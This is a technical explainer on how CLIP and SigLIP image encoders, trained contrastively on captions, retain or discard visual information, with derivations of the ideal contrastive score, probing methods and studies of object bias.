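# What CLIP and SigLIP image encoders keep and discard of an image

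## From image to language model: encoders, patch tokens and connectors

CLIP and SigLIP are image encoders, neural networks that turn an image into vectors (lists of numbers). OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 and Google DeepMind introduced SigLIP in 2023. Both were trained on web images paired with text, and learned to match each image with its own caption rather than another image's. Many vision-language models (VLMs), language models that take images as input and generate text, use CLIP, SigLIP or a successor to encode images.

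Captions leave out most of an image. The caption "our dog at the beach" does not record which way the dog faces, how many people stand behind it or where the horizon is in the frame. Does a language model that receives an image through CLIP or SigLIP get the image's visual content, or only what captions usually include?

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, expect training on captions to lose information, because "captions only approximate the rich information in images". An early test reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, also suggests this. The team first tried to find duplicate images by comparing CLIP's vectors, and different soccer balls, or different flowers of the same species, came out as almost perfectly similar. But two copies of one picture of fur or stripes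 could get surprisingly low similarity if they had been resized with different algorithms. Fine texture therefore still affected the vectors, although no caption would mention it.

### How a vision transformer cuts up an image

The CLIP and SigLIP encoders inside VLMs are usually vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to pieces of images instead of words. The network cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed width. It then adds a learned position vector to mark where the patch came from. At the start of training, the position vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network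 has to learn all spatial relations from data.

The sequence also includes one extra vector, the class token, which does not correspond to any patch. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, which updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors, and a small feed-forward network that processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so detail from early layers can reach the final layer. The output vectors at the patch positions are the patch tokens.

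In the name ViT-L/14, "L" stands for "Large", a vision transformer with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, and "14" means that each patch is 14 by 14 pixels.

### Pairing images with captions

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, together on 400 million image-text pairs. A learned matrix maps the image encoder's final class token to the pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole image. The text encoder produces a vector of the same length for the caption. Training raises the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between vectors from true pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs in the same batch of 32,768. Encoders trained this way are called contrastive encoders.

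After training, the same comparison works as a classifier. The user writes each candidate label as a phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the new task.

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which keeps CLIP's two encoders but changes the loss. CLIP's loss scores each caption's match to an image relative to the other captions in the batch, while SigLIP's classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or not. Zhai and colleagues kept at most 16 text tokens (words or pieces of words) of each caption in the English-language training runs.

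The contrastive loss compares only pooled embeddings. In CLIP's vision transformer, it shapes the patch tokens indirectly, through the class token's attention to them. The patch tokens output by the last layer do not affect the loss, because no further attention layer passes their information to the class token. Most VLMs nevertheless take patch tokens from the encoder.

### Encoders trained without captions

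To test whether training on captions makes an encoder lose image information, researchers need a similar encoder trained only on images for comparison. They usually choose DINO or its successor, DINOv2.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained DINO with two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. They cut several large and small crops from each image. The teacher processes only the large crops, the student processes all of them, and training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Centering and sharpening the teacher's output prevents both copies from giving the same answer for every image. The resulting features, learned without labels, contained the layout of the scene and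 the boundaries of objects.

DINOv2, which Oquab and colleagues trained on 142 million images, adds a second, patch-level task. Training hides some patches from the student, which must reproduce the teacher's vectors at those positions. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the sum of the two losses as alignment of whole views plus refinement of patches. So DINOv2's patch tokens are trained directly, unlike CLIP's.

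DINO also learns to discard some information. Caron and colleagues distorted the crops with colour jitter, blur and solarization (a partial inversion of brightness), and the loss penalizes the student when its output changes with the distortion, which favours features that ignore exact colour. CLIP's only distortion was a random square crop. The training images also differ. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP and SigLIP learned from web images such as sketches and diagrams, which DINOv2's data lack. A gap between CLIP and DINOv2 on a test may therefore come from these differences rather than from the captions.

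### From encoder to language model

Karamcheti and colleagues describe the common VLM design as three functions applied in sequence. A vision encoder V maps the image x to a sequence of patch tokens, p = V(x). A connector F, which many papers call the projector, maps each patch token separately to a vector of the width the language model expects, e = F(p). The language model then receives these vectors in one sequence with the vectors for the user's words and generates text one token at a time. No step translates the image into words first, and the connector's output vectors, though they lie in the language model's input space, need not correspond to any word.

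LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is the simplest case because its connector is a single learned matrix. The first stage of training adjusted only that matrix, on 595,000 captioned images. The second adjusted the matrix and the language model on instructions and answers about images. The CLIP encoder stayed frozen throughout, so training could not recover anything it had discarded. LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and used the version of CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels.

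The original LLaVA scored 90.92 percent on a set of school science questions using patch tokens from before CLIP's last layer, and 89.96 percent using those from after it. "Visual Instruction Tuning", the paper that introduced LLaVA, hypothesizes that the last layer focuses more on global and abstract properties, and the layer before it on local detail. This is consistent with how CLIP is trained, since its loss does not depend on the final patch tokens. However, the gap is under one point, and some of the questions can be answered without the image.

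Newer VLMs vary this design. Gemma 3 uses a frozen SigLIP encoder, while Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2 and trains it further together with the rest of the model, according to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026). Qwen2.5-VL's developers started with an encoder trained the way CLIP was and then, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes, trained it together with the connector and language model. Findings about an off-the-shelf CLIP encoder may not hold for one trained further in this way.

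SigLIP 2 combines SigLIP's loss with a captioning and localization task and, for the last fifth of training, with self-distillation and masked prediction of the kind DINOv2 uses (Xia and Liu, 2026, course slides *CLIP → SigLIP 2*). *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks SigLIP 2 variants highest among the encoders it tests inside small VLMs. Molmo 2 also uses SigLIP 2, whereas Gemma-4-12B has no vision encoder and maps raw patches into the language model with one matrix, as *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) notes.

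### Three representations and their sizes

An image can have up to three representations on its way to the language model: the pooled embedding, the patch tokens and the connector's output. Results about one do not necessarily hold for the others. Many well-known findings about CLIP concern the pooled embedding, which LLaVA-type VLMs do not use.

The patch tokens from CLIP ViT-L/14 are large enough that their size does not force the encoder to lose anything. A 336 by 336 pixel image has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values, counting red, green and blue separately. The encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square, and turns the 588 values in each patch into a patch token of 1,024 numbers. The patch tokens hold 589,824 numbers in all, which is more than the image itself, so if something is missing from them, training is the reason.

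The pooled embedding has 768 numbers, one for every 441 pixel values. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so an image contains less information than its pixel count suggests, but the embedding may still be too small to hold all of it.

The connector can also reduce the number of tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patch tokens. The model averages each block of 4 by 4 tokens into one and passes the resulting 256 tokens through a linear projection. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that each token has 1,152 numbers in the encoder and 2,560 in the language model of the 4B version.

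| Stage | CLIP ViT-L/14, as in LLaVA-1.5 | SigLIP, as in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 338,688 | 2,408,448 |
| Patch tokens | 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 | 4,096 × 1,152 = 4,718,592 |
| After averaging | no averaging | 256 × 1,152 = 294,912 |
| Connector output | 576 vectors | 256 × 2,560 = 655,360 |

After averaging, Gemma 3 represents the image with about one number for every eight pixel values. The projection then makes the vectors wider, but it cannot restore what the averaging removed.

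All of these counts start from the resized image. A 12-megapixel photo has 36 million pixel values, and shrinking it to 336 by 336 pixels leaves less than 1% of them. This loss, rather than the encoder's training on captions, can make a VLM misread a distant street sign. To limit it, Liu and colleagues also built a high-resolution variant of LLaVA-1.5 that cuts the image into tiles, encodes each tile separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image.

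### Absent, hard to read out, or unused

If a user asks a VLM which way an arrow in an image points and it answers incorrectly, at least three things could have gone wrong between the image and the answer.

The features may not encode the arrow's direction. Two images that differ only in that direction then produce the same or nearly the same features, and no later component can distinguish them.

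The information may be present but hard to read out. The features differ between the two images, but in a way too tangled for a simple procedure to exploit. In information theory, processing an image can never add information about it, but can make that information easier to use for a limited family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. *Data Checklist* (2024) calls the amount that such a family can extract "usable" information. The encoder's features can therefore contain less information than the pixels in the strict sense, but far more usable information.

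Alternatively, a simple procedure may be able to recover the direction from the features, but the language model doesn't use it and answers wrongly. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research that traces some failures on basic shapes and simple visual arithmetic to the language model rather than the encoder, whose features were adequate.

If information is missing from the encoder's output, the model needs a different encoder or further training of the current one. A more capable connector might be enough if the information is present but hard to separate from the rest. If the language model doesn't use the information it receives, a better encoder may change little.

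CLIP's results on handwritten digits show how easily the first two cases can be confused. Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, and it got 99.2 percent of the digits in the MNIST dataset right, so the features had kept the digits' shapes. Zero-shot classification, which compares the features with text, got only 88.4 percent right, less than the 92.5 percent of a linear classifier on the raw pixels. That score alone would suggest that CLIP had lost the shapes. On most of their datasets, zero-shot classification trailed a trained linear classifier by 10 to 25 points.

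### What a probe shows

The trained classifier in the digit example is a probe. To build one, a researcher freezes the encoder, collects its features for images with known answers, trains a small classifier to predict the answers from the features, and tests it on new images. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe is one kind of readout, which is any procedure for extracting an answer directly from features. The comparison with text is also a readout.

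A high score means that the features contain information about the answer in a form that this classifier can extract. But some of the accuracy may come from what the classifier itself has learned. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task, which involves training the same probe on the inputs with random labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe has found the property or something spurious.

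In their tests on language models, linear probes tended to be selective and more complex probes did not, which is one reason researchers prefer linear ones. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply elsewhere. For images, simpler baselines can serve much of the same purpose. One is a probe on raw pixels, which gets 92.5 percent on MNIST, only 6.7 points below the 99.2 percent. Another is a probe on an untrained network, since even random features can carry a lot of information.

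A low score is harder to interpret. The information may be absent, the probe may be too weak, or it may have had too few examples. Absence becomes plausible only when strong probes with plenty of data also fail. A probe on the pooled embedding tests only that embedding, so its failure is weak evidence about what the patch tokens contain.

Even a perfect score does not rule out the third possibility. The researcher trains the probe separately from the model, so the result is a correlation between features and answers. Belinkov stresses that this correlation does not show whether the model itself relies on the information the probe finds. To find out, researchers have to intervene by changing the features and checking whether the model's output changes.

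## What the contrastive loss rewards an image encoder for keeping

CLIP and SigLIP learn by scoring pooled image embeddings against caption vectors. For an idealized encoder, the best possible scores follow a simple formula, which determines which differences between images the pooled embedding must keep and which it must drop. Real encoders fall short of this ideal in several ways, some of which allow extra visual information to remain.

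### The two losses

In a batch of N image-caption pairs, let uᵢ be the pooled embedding of image i and vⱼ the vector of caption j. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product uᵢ·vⱼ equals their cosine similarity. CLIP divides it by the temperature τ to get a score, sᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ / τ, and minimizes a loss known as InfoNCE:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

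The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image i, out of the N captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption i, out of the N images. A model that scores all pairs equally has a loss of log N, which is 10.4 for CLIP's batches of 32,768 (logarithms here are natural).

CLIP learns the temperature τ during training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that τ starts at 0.07 and converges to 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If one caption's cosine similarity to an image is 0.05 higher than another's, the closer caption gets about twice the other's probability at τ = 0.07 and 148 times at τ = 0.01.

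SigLIP's pair-by-pair loss covers all N² possible pairs in the batch:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t uᵢ·vⱼ + b) )

Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) turns any number into a probability, zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one, t plays the part of 1/τ, and b is a learned offset. Zhai and colleagues start t at 10 and b at −10. (The sign of b here follows their pseudocode. Their printed formula has it the other way round.)

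### The ideal score

For each image I in a CLIP batch, one of the N captions is the image's own and comes from p(T | I), the distribution of captions T that the image might have. The other captions are random draws from p(T), the distribution of captions in the whole dataset. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given caption is the right one is proportional to p(T | I) / p(T). CLIP gives each caption a probability proportional to exp(s), so its probabilities are correct if exp(s) equals this ratio times a factor that doesn't depend on the caption.

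The half of the loss that picks an image for each caption gives the same condition with the roles swapped, so there the factor can't depend on the image. To satisfy both halves, the factor has to be a constant, and the ideal score is

s*(I, T) = log [ p(I, T) / (p(I) p(T)) ] + constant.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If one caption in 10,000 is "a poodle", but a certain photo of a poodle would get this caption one time in 20, the ratio is 500 and its logarithm is 6.2. If the caption "my photo" were equally likely for every image, its ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

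*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates the proof that no score function can do better than this one in the limit of large batches. *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2025) shows how CLIP's loss penalizes departures from that optimum. Up to a constant, the loss is the average of two divergences. One compares the true distribution of captions given an image with the model's, and the other does the same for images given a caption. Minimizing the loss therefore means learning to predict captions from images and images from captions, although CLIP never generates either.

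SigLIP's ideal score differs from CLIP's only in the constant. A batch contains N true pairs and N(N − 1) mismatched ones, so the odds that a given pair is true are p(I, T) / ((N − 1) p(I) p(T)). The best input to the sigmoid σ is the logarithm of these odds, which is the pointwise mutual information minus log(N − 1). The offset b can supply the −log(N − 1) term. For a batch of 32,768, b should be about −10.4, close to its starting value of −10.

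A mismatched caption can still fit an image, since a batch may contain several photos of dogs. The labels assume that mismatched pairs are unrelated, which Zhai and colleagues acknowledge is imperfect. These accidental matches don't change the ideal score, because p(T) already accounts for them. Both losses have the same target, so replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's shouldn't by itself change which visual information is worth keeping.

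### Images with the same captions

Imagine two photographs A and B of the same street, one taken with the camera level and one with it slightly tilted. Suppose that the tilt has no effect at all on what people write, so p(T | A) = p(T | B) for every caption T. The ratio in the ideal score can also be written as p(T | I) / p(T), so at the optimum A and B have the same score with every caption. The scores are dot products divided by the temperature, which gives

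(u_A − u_B) · v(T) = 0 for every caption T.

The difference between the two embeddings, u_A − u_B, is therefore perpendicular to every caption vector. If the caption vectors span the embedding space, meaning that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them, only the zero vector is perpendicular to them all. Then u_A = u_B, and the pooled embedding keeps no information about the tilt.

The converse holds without the assumption about spanning. If some caption is more likely for A than for B, their ideal scores with it differ, so their embeddings must differ too. An embedding that reaches the ideal score therefore preserves everything in the image that helps to predict its caption.

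Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because adding the original data would not improve the prediction. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) extends this view to imperfect training. It describes minimizing a contrastive loss as essentially searching for approximately sufficient statistics, and credits an earlier analysis with showing that CLIP's trained encoders have this property. Its own analysis covers encoders trained on two distorted copies of the same image, with the second copy replacing the caption. Such an encoder needs to preserve whatever predicts the other copy, which may well include a texture that no caption would mention.

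A visual feature can help predict a caption that doesn't mention it. For example, tilted photos may more often be casual snapshots, and people may caption snapshots with first names instead of descriptions. Tilt would then correlate with the text even if nobody ever wrote about it. Captions can also name something without the embedding preserving it precisely. If people call both crows and ravens "crow", and nothing else in their captions differs, the ideal embedding is the same for both birds.

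Uesaka and colleagues build a linear classifier from the caption vectors, much as CLIP's zero-shot classification does, and prove a bound on how far it falls short of the best possible classifier. The shortfall is small if the captions assigned to each class are about as probable for an image as the class itself, and if, within a class, the wording depends little on the image. If the model's scores differ from the ideal scores by up to Δ, the classifier's loss changes by at most 2Δ. So when the model's scores are close to ideal, a linear classifier can easily extract the categories that captions distinguish. The bound guarantees little for a class such as "tilted by more than five degrees", which few captions mention.

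### Linear encoders and the cross-covariance

An encoder with a limited number of dimensions can't preserve everything that predicts captions. In a simplified model, we can calculate what the encoder discards first. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) replaces both encoders with matrices. The image encoder computes G₁x from a list of image features x, the text encoder computes G₂y from a list of caption features y, and each output has r numbers. The score is the dot product of the two outputs, without rescaling them to length 1.

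The result depends on the image-caption cross-covariance, a table of how strongly each image feature varies with each caption feature across matching images and captions. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into pairs of directions, one among the image features and one among the caption features. The pairs are ordered from strongest to weakest, with strength measured by the singular value.

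Nakada and colleagues show that each step of gradient descent on the CLIP loss (plus a penalty on large weights) moves the encoders toward the top r directions of a weighted cross-covariance. This table adds up the true pairs and subtracts the mismatched ones, with weights that change as the encoders learn. With a simpler loss, linear in the scores, the table is the ordinary cross-covariance S, and the best encoders satisfy

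G₁ᵀG₂ = (1/ρ) × (the first r terms of the decomposition of S),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. If all r singular values are above zero, the image encoder is literally a projection followed by a change of coordinates. It preserves the part of x that lies along the top r image directions and deletes everything perpendicular to them.

Baptista and colleagues solve the problem for CLIP's loss, assuming linear encoders, no rescaling to length 1 and Gaussian data. The solution again uses the top r directions of a cross-covariance, but one computed after whitening, which transforms the image features and the text features separately so that each feature has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others in its set. Whitening removes any advantage for properties that change a lot of pixels. A small logo can therefore have a large effect on the encoder's output if it is correlated with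 the text, while a brightness shift across the whole image has none if it is uncorrelated with the text. With enough dimensions, the fitted model also predicts the right average caption features for each image, but the spread it predicts around that average is as wide as the spread across the whole dataset.

### An example with three features

Suppose an image has only three independent features, object, colour and camera tilt, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A caption also has three features. Its object word always matches the image's object. Its colour word matches the image's colour in 30 percent of captions and is 0 in the rest, which don't mention colour. Its phrasing is independent of the image.

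The covariance between object and object word is 1, and the covariance between colour and colour word is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Tilt has a covariance of 0 with every caption feature, and the remaining entries are 0 because of independence. The singular values are therefore 1, 0.3 and 0, and each corresponds to a single image feature. Setting ρ to 1 gives the following embeddings.

| Embedding size | Image embedding | What happens to each feature |
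|---|---|---|
| 1 | (object) | Colour and tilt are gone |
| 2 | (object, 0.55 × colour) | Only tilt is gone |
| 3 | (object, 0.55 × colour, free) | The loss is the same with or without tilt |

The factor is 0.55, the square root of 0.3, because the strength of colour is divided evenly between the two encoders. The loss determines only the product of the two encoders' factors, so the image encoder could equally represent colour at full size while the text encoder shrinks it to 0.3.

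With one dimension, the encoder drops colour even though captions mention it, because encoding the object lowers the loss more. With three dimensions, the encoder has room for tilt, but including it doesn't lower the loss. The image encoder can put tilt in the third position without raising the loss as long as the text encoder puts 0 there, since the product is then always 0. If the starting weights carry tilt in this way, the gradient of the simplified loss won't remove it, though an added penalty on the size of the weights would shrink it over time.

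Whitening is kinder to rarely mentioned features. The colour word has a variance of only 0.3, so after rescaling, colour's strength rises from 0.3 to 0.55. Something mentioned in 1 percent of captions would go from 0.01 to 0.1. The order of the three features stays the same. (The example isn't Gaussian, so Baptista and colleagues' formula is only a guide here.)

Omission also differs from random error. If half of the training captions belonged to the wrong images, the singular values would fall to 0.5, 0.15 and 0, but the encoder would still keep the same directions. Nakada and colleagues prove, for their linear loss, that training can recover the shared features as long as a non-negligible share of the pairs is correct. When people consistently leave colour out of captions, only colour's singular value falls, and more data of the same kind doesn't raise it.

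### When training provably recovers only what is shared

In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for neural encoders, which aren't linear. They assume that three types of hidden factors generate each image-text pair. Content factors are identical in the image and the text. Style factors are also shared, but each has some chance of differing between the two. Modality-specific factors affect only the image or only the text.

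The theorem requires that all factors are continuous, that every combination of their values is possible, and that smooth, invertible functions generate the image and the text from their factors. It also requires an embedding with exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors, and encoders that reach the minimum of an idealized loss with infinitely many mismatched examples. Under these conditions, each encoder's output is an invertible function of the content alone, so the embedding contains all of the content, possibly scrambled, and no information about style or modality-specific factors beyond what the content implies.

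The two parts of the idealized loss suggest why this happens. One part pulls the embeddings of a true pair together. If the image encoder includes a factor that is missing from the text, the match gets worse, because the text encoder can't reproduce that factor. The other part rewards embeddings for spreading out over the available space, so the encoders can't get a match by giving every input the same output or by leaving out some of the content.

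Daunhawer and colleagues tested this on simulated data. They trained encoders with the usual InfoNCE loss, then tried to predict each group of factors from the embeddings with a nonlinear probe. They report R², the share of a factor's variance that the probe explains. When the factors were independent, R² was at least 0.99 for content and 0.00 for both style and modality-specific factors. When content influenced style, R² for style rose to 0.87, which seems to contradict the theorem.

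To check, they shuffled the content at test time, which broke its link to style. In models trained for longer, R² for style was then 0.03, so the first probe had mostly been inferring style from the content. A probe on CLIP's features could similarly infer camera angle, for example, from the objects in an image, if certain objects tend to appear from certain angles.

They then made a more realistic dataset of rendered scenes with short descriptions of, for example, a green teapot on the middle right. The text always gave the object's shape and rough position. It named the colour using one of three palettes, chosen at random, so the colour word was only loosely related to the colour in the image. It never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour.

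Embeddings with more than three or four dimensions contained shape and position, and larger ones also contained the object's colour. At every size tested, the image encoder mostly discarded rotation, spotlight position and background colour, which the text never described. This experiment is the closest test here of what the ideal score implies for a feature like tilt, although it used a small network trained from scratch on simple scenes.

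The text encoder kept some information about how a description was phrased, although the theorem implies it should discard this because phrasing carries no information about the image. Its embedding could be used to identify which of five phrasings a description had with 48 to 80 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors.

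Their follow-up simulations only partly support that explanation. When style or modality-specific factors were discrete and content was continuous, probes did no better than chance on the discrete factors, as the theorem predicts. But a substantial amount of style entered the embedding when content was discrete and had few possible values. The ideal score suggests why, since style is partly shared and helps to match pairs, and content with few values leaves room for it. Phrasing doesn't help to match pairs, so its presence remains unexplained. The text encoder may not have reached the optimum, or it may have stored phrasing in a direction that doesn't affect the scores, as the image encoder could with tilt in the three-feature example.

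Real captions consist mostly of discrete choices such as "dog" or "red", so we shouldn't expect the theorem's clean separation to hold exactly for CLIP.

### How far this carries over to real encoders

Almost all visual properties have some effect on captions. Suppose that captions mention tilt for one in 1,000 tilted photos and, by mistake, for one in 100,000 level ones. A caption that mentions tilt is then 100 times as likely for a tilted photo, so its ideal score should be ln 100 ≈ 4.6 higher for a tilted photo than for a level one that is otherwise the same. At a temperature of 0.01, that is a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.046, which is possible even if the two photos' embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with each other. Two nearly identical pooled embeddings can therefore differ in a way that a sensitive readout would detect.

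But learning such a difference barely lowers the loss. If half of all photos are tilted and the tilt is unrelated to everything else, ignoring it raises the lowest achievable loss by about 0.0003. Recognizing which of 1,000 equally common objects is in the photo, when captions always name it, lowers the loss by log 1,000 = 6.9, more than 20,000 times as much. An encoder with limited capacity and training time should therefore learn objects first, which fits the object bias that researchers have measured in CLIP.

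The number of embedding dimensions limits the scores an encoder pair can produce, because dot products of short vectors can't produce every pattern of scores. In *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Stuart and Wolf (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, two separate encoders with a learned temperature can approximate any joint distribution of images and captions as closely as desired. But the proof allows as many embedding dimensions as necessary, and they give a case where too few dimensions leave an error that no encoder can remove.

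In their example, the "image" a and the "caption" b are single numbers between −1 and 1, and the ideal score is cos(π(a − b)) + cos(2π(a − b)). The first cosine equals cos(πa)cos(πb) + sin(πa)sin(πb), which is a dot product of two-dimensional vectors, and the second cosine needs two more dimensions. An exact match therefore requires four dimensions, however large the networks are. If even single numbers can require four dimensions, 768 are unlikely to be enough for web images and their captions.

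Training may also fail to find the best encoder the architecture allows. Uesaka and colleagues point out that the optimization problem is non-convex, so gradient descent may not find the best solution. Stuart and Wolf leave open whether training finds the encoders they prove exist. An imperfect encoder may therefore lack captioned details that the ideal embedding would contain, or keep differences that the ideal embedding would erase.

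Another gap comes from assuming that caption vectors span the embedding space. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, examined a CLIP model's embeddings of COCO, a standard set of captioned photos. The image and caption embeddings had each collapsed into part of the space, and the two parts overlapped only partly. Yi et al. trace the modality gap to this collapse. COCO's captions describe everyday scenes, so more varied text might occupy more of the space.

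Any component of an image embedding that is perpendicular to all caption vectors has no effect on the scores. If two images have identical caption probabilities, their embeddings can differ only in the direction of this component, because the rest must match and every embedding has length 1. The component might encode the tilt or something else left over from earlier layers, or nothing useful. A probe trained on the pooled embedding could detect such information even though a comparison with text can't.

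The largest limitation of these results for VLMs is that they apply only to the vectors in the dot product. In CLIP ViT-L/14, they only partly constrain even the class token, because projecting its 1,024 numbers to the pooled embedding's 768 leaves at least 256 dimensions that can vary without changing the embedding. They constrain the patch tokens even less, since the loss shapes those only indirectly. An encoder could reach the ideal score exactly and give a tilted and a level photo of the same street identical pooled embeddings, while the patch tokens it passes to a language model still clearly differ between the two photos.

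## How captions decide what is kept: named objects and visible text

An image encoder produces its embedding without access to the caption. A photo of a brown dog on a beach might be captioned "dog", "brown dog" or "our summer holiday", and the same embedding has to match any of them. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, call the difference between what an image shows and what its caption says information imbalance. They argue that an encoder best matches its captions by focusing on what they usually mention and representing everything else at a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions.

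A two-dimensional example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one axis stands for the object and the other for colour, and the text encoder maps "dog" to (1, 0) and "brown dog" to (0.71, 0.71). If every caption names the colour, the image embedding with the highest average similarity to its captions is also (0.71, 0.71), and colour makes up half of its squared length. That share falls to 15 percent if half of the captions name the colour, and to 2 percent if one in five does, so it shrinks much faster than the share of captions that name the colour, though it doesn't reach zero. This example ignores the part of the loss that pushes mismatched pairs apart.

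### Measuring object bias

Earlier work had inferred an object bias from CLIP's weaker performance on attributes, such as colour or material, than on objects. But attributes may simply be harder to recognize. Schrodi and colleagues instead measure the bias in the embeddings themselves, with what they call the Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD):

MOAD = ½ × [ average over objects of (s⁺ − s⁻) − average over attributes of (s⁺ − s⁻) ]

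For the object "dog", s⁺ is the average cosine similarity between the pooled embeddings of two dog images, and s⁻ is the average similarity between those of a dog image and an image without a dog. If sharing an object raises similarity by 0.30 on average and sharing an attribute raises it by 0.10, MOAD is 0.10. A positive MOAD means that objects affect similarity more than attributes do.

Most of the 98 contrastive encoders tested had a positive MOAD, which indicates a bias toward objects over attributes. Encoders trained on more than 140 million image-text pairs were less biased than those trained on fewer. But a lower object bias did not predict better attribute recognition, especially among models trained on large datasets. Models that recognized objects better also tended to recognize attributes better.

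This makes sense because MOAD measures how strongly a property affects similarity, while recognition only requires the effect to be detectable. In the two-dimensional example, colour could account for just 2 percent of an embedding's squared length and still be represented exactly.

### Probability given the image

To find the cause of the bias, Schrodi and colleagues built a dataset with images and captions they could control. Each image shows a handwritten digit with five attributes: stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Each caption is a string of words in random order, such as "5-large-yellow". The team trained small CLIP models on these pairs and changed only which factors the captions named.

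Schrodi and colleagues trained five models. Each model's captions always named one factor, which differed between models, and a second factor chosen at random. Every model became biased towards the factor that its captions always named, so a model can have a colour or thickness bias as easily as an object bias. The bias was larger in the image encoder than in the text encoder. Schrodi and colleagues expected this, because the text encoder receives the caption as input and can encode all of it, since the image will almost certainly show the same things.

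Objects dominate in CLIP even though attribute words occur more often than object words in LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion web images with captions. Schrodi and colleagues attribute this to how likely a word is to appear in a caption given the image. For example, people who caption a photo of a giraffe will usually use the rare word "giraffe", but most captions of photos with something white in them don't include the common word "white".

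They also tested this with the digits. Every caption named the digit, so each of the ten digit words appeared in 10 percent of captions. They then varied how often captions named the attributes. The table's example is swelling, which a caption could describe as "swelling" or "no swelling".

| Captions that describe swelling | Captions with each of the two descriptions | MOAD at three embedding sizes |
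|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| 47% | 23% | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| 73% | 37% | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The bias towards digits is largest in the first row, where all words are equally frequent. It persists in the next two rows, where attribute words are more frequent than digit words. Overall word frequency therefore can't explain the bias.

Some bias remains in the last row, where every caption names every factor, so probability given the image doesn't fully explain it either. One possible reason is that the digit, which has ten values, can lower the loss by up to log 10 = 2.3, while swelling can lower it by at most log 2 = 0.7.

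### Details that captions leave out or get wrong

The attributes in these experiments appeared in at least some captions. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested attributes that the captions never mention. They used real photographs of objects with known colour, shape, size, camera height and background colour. They wrote captions that named only the colour, then colour and shape, and so on up to all five. Nonlinear probes on the image embeddings predicted the named attributes accurately and the others poorly. Daunhawer and colleagues had found much the same with rendered scenes.

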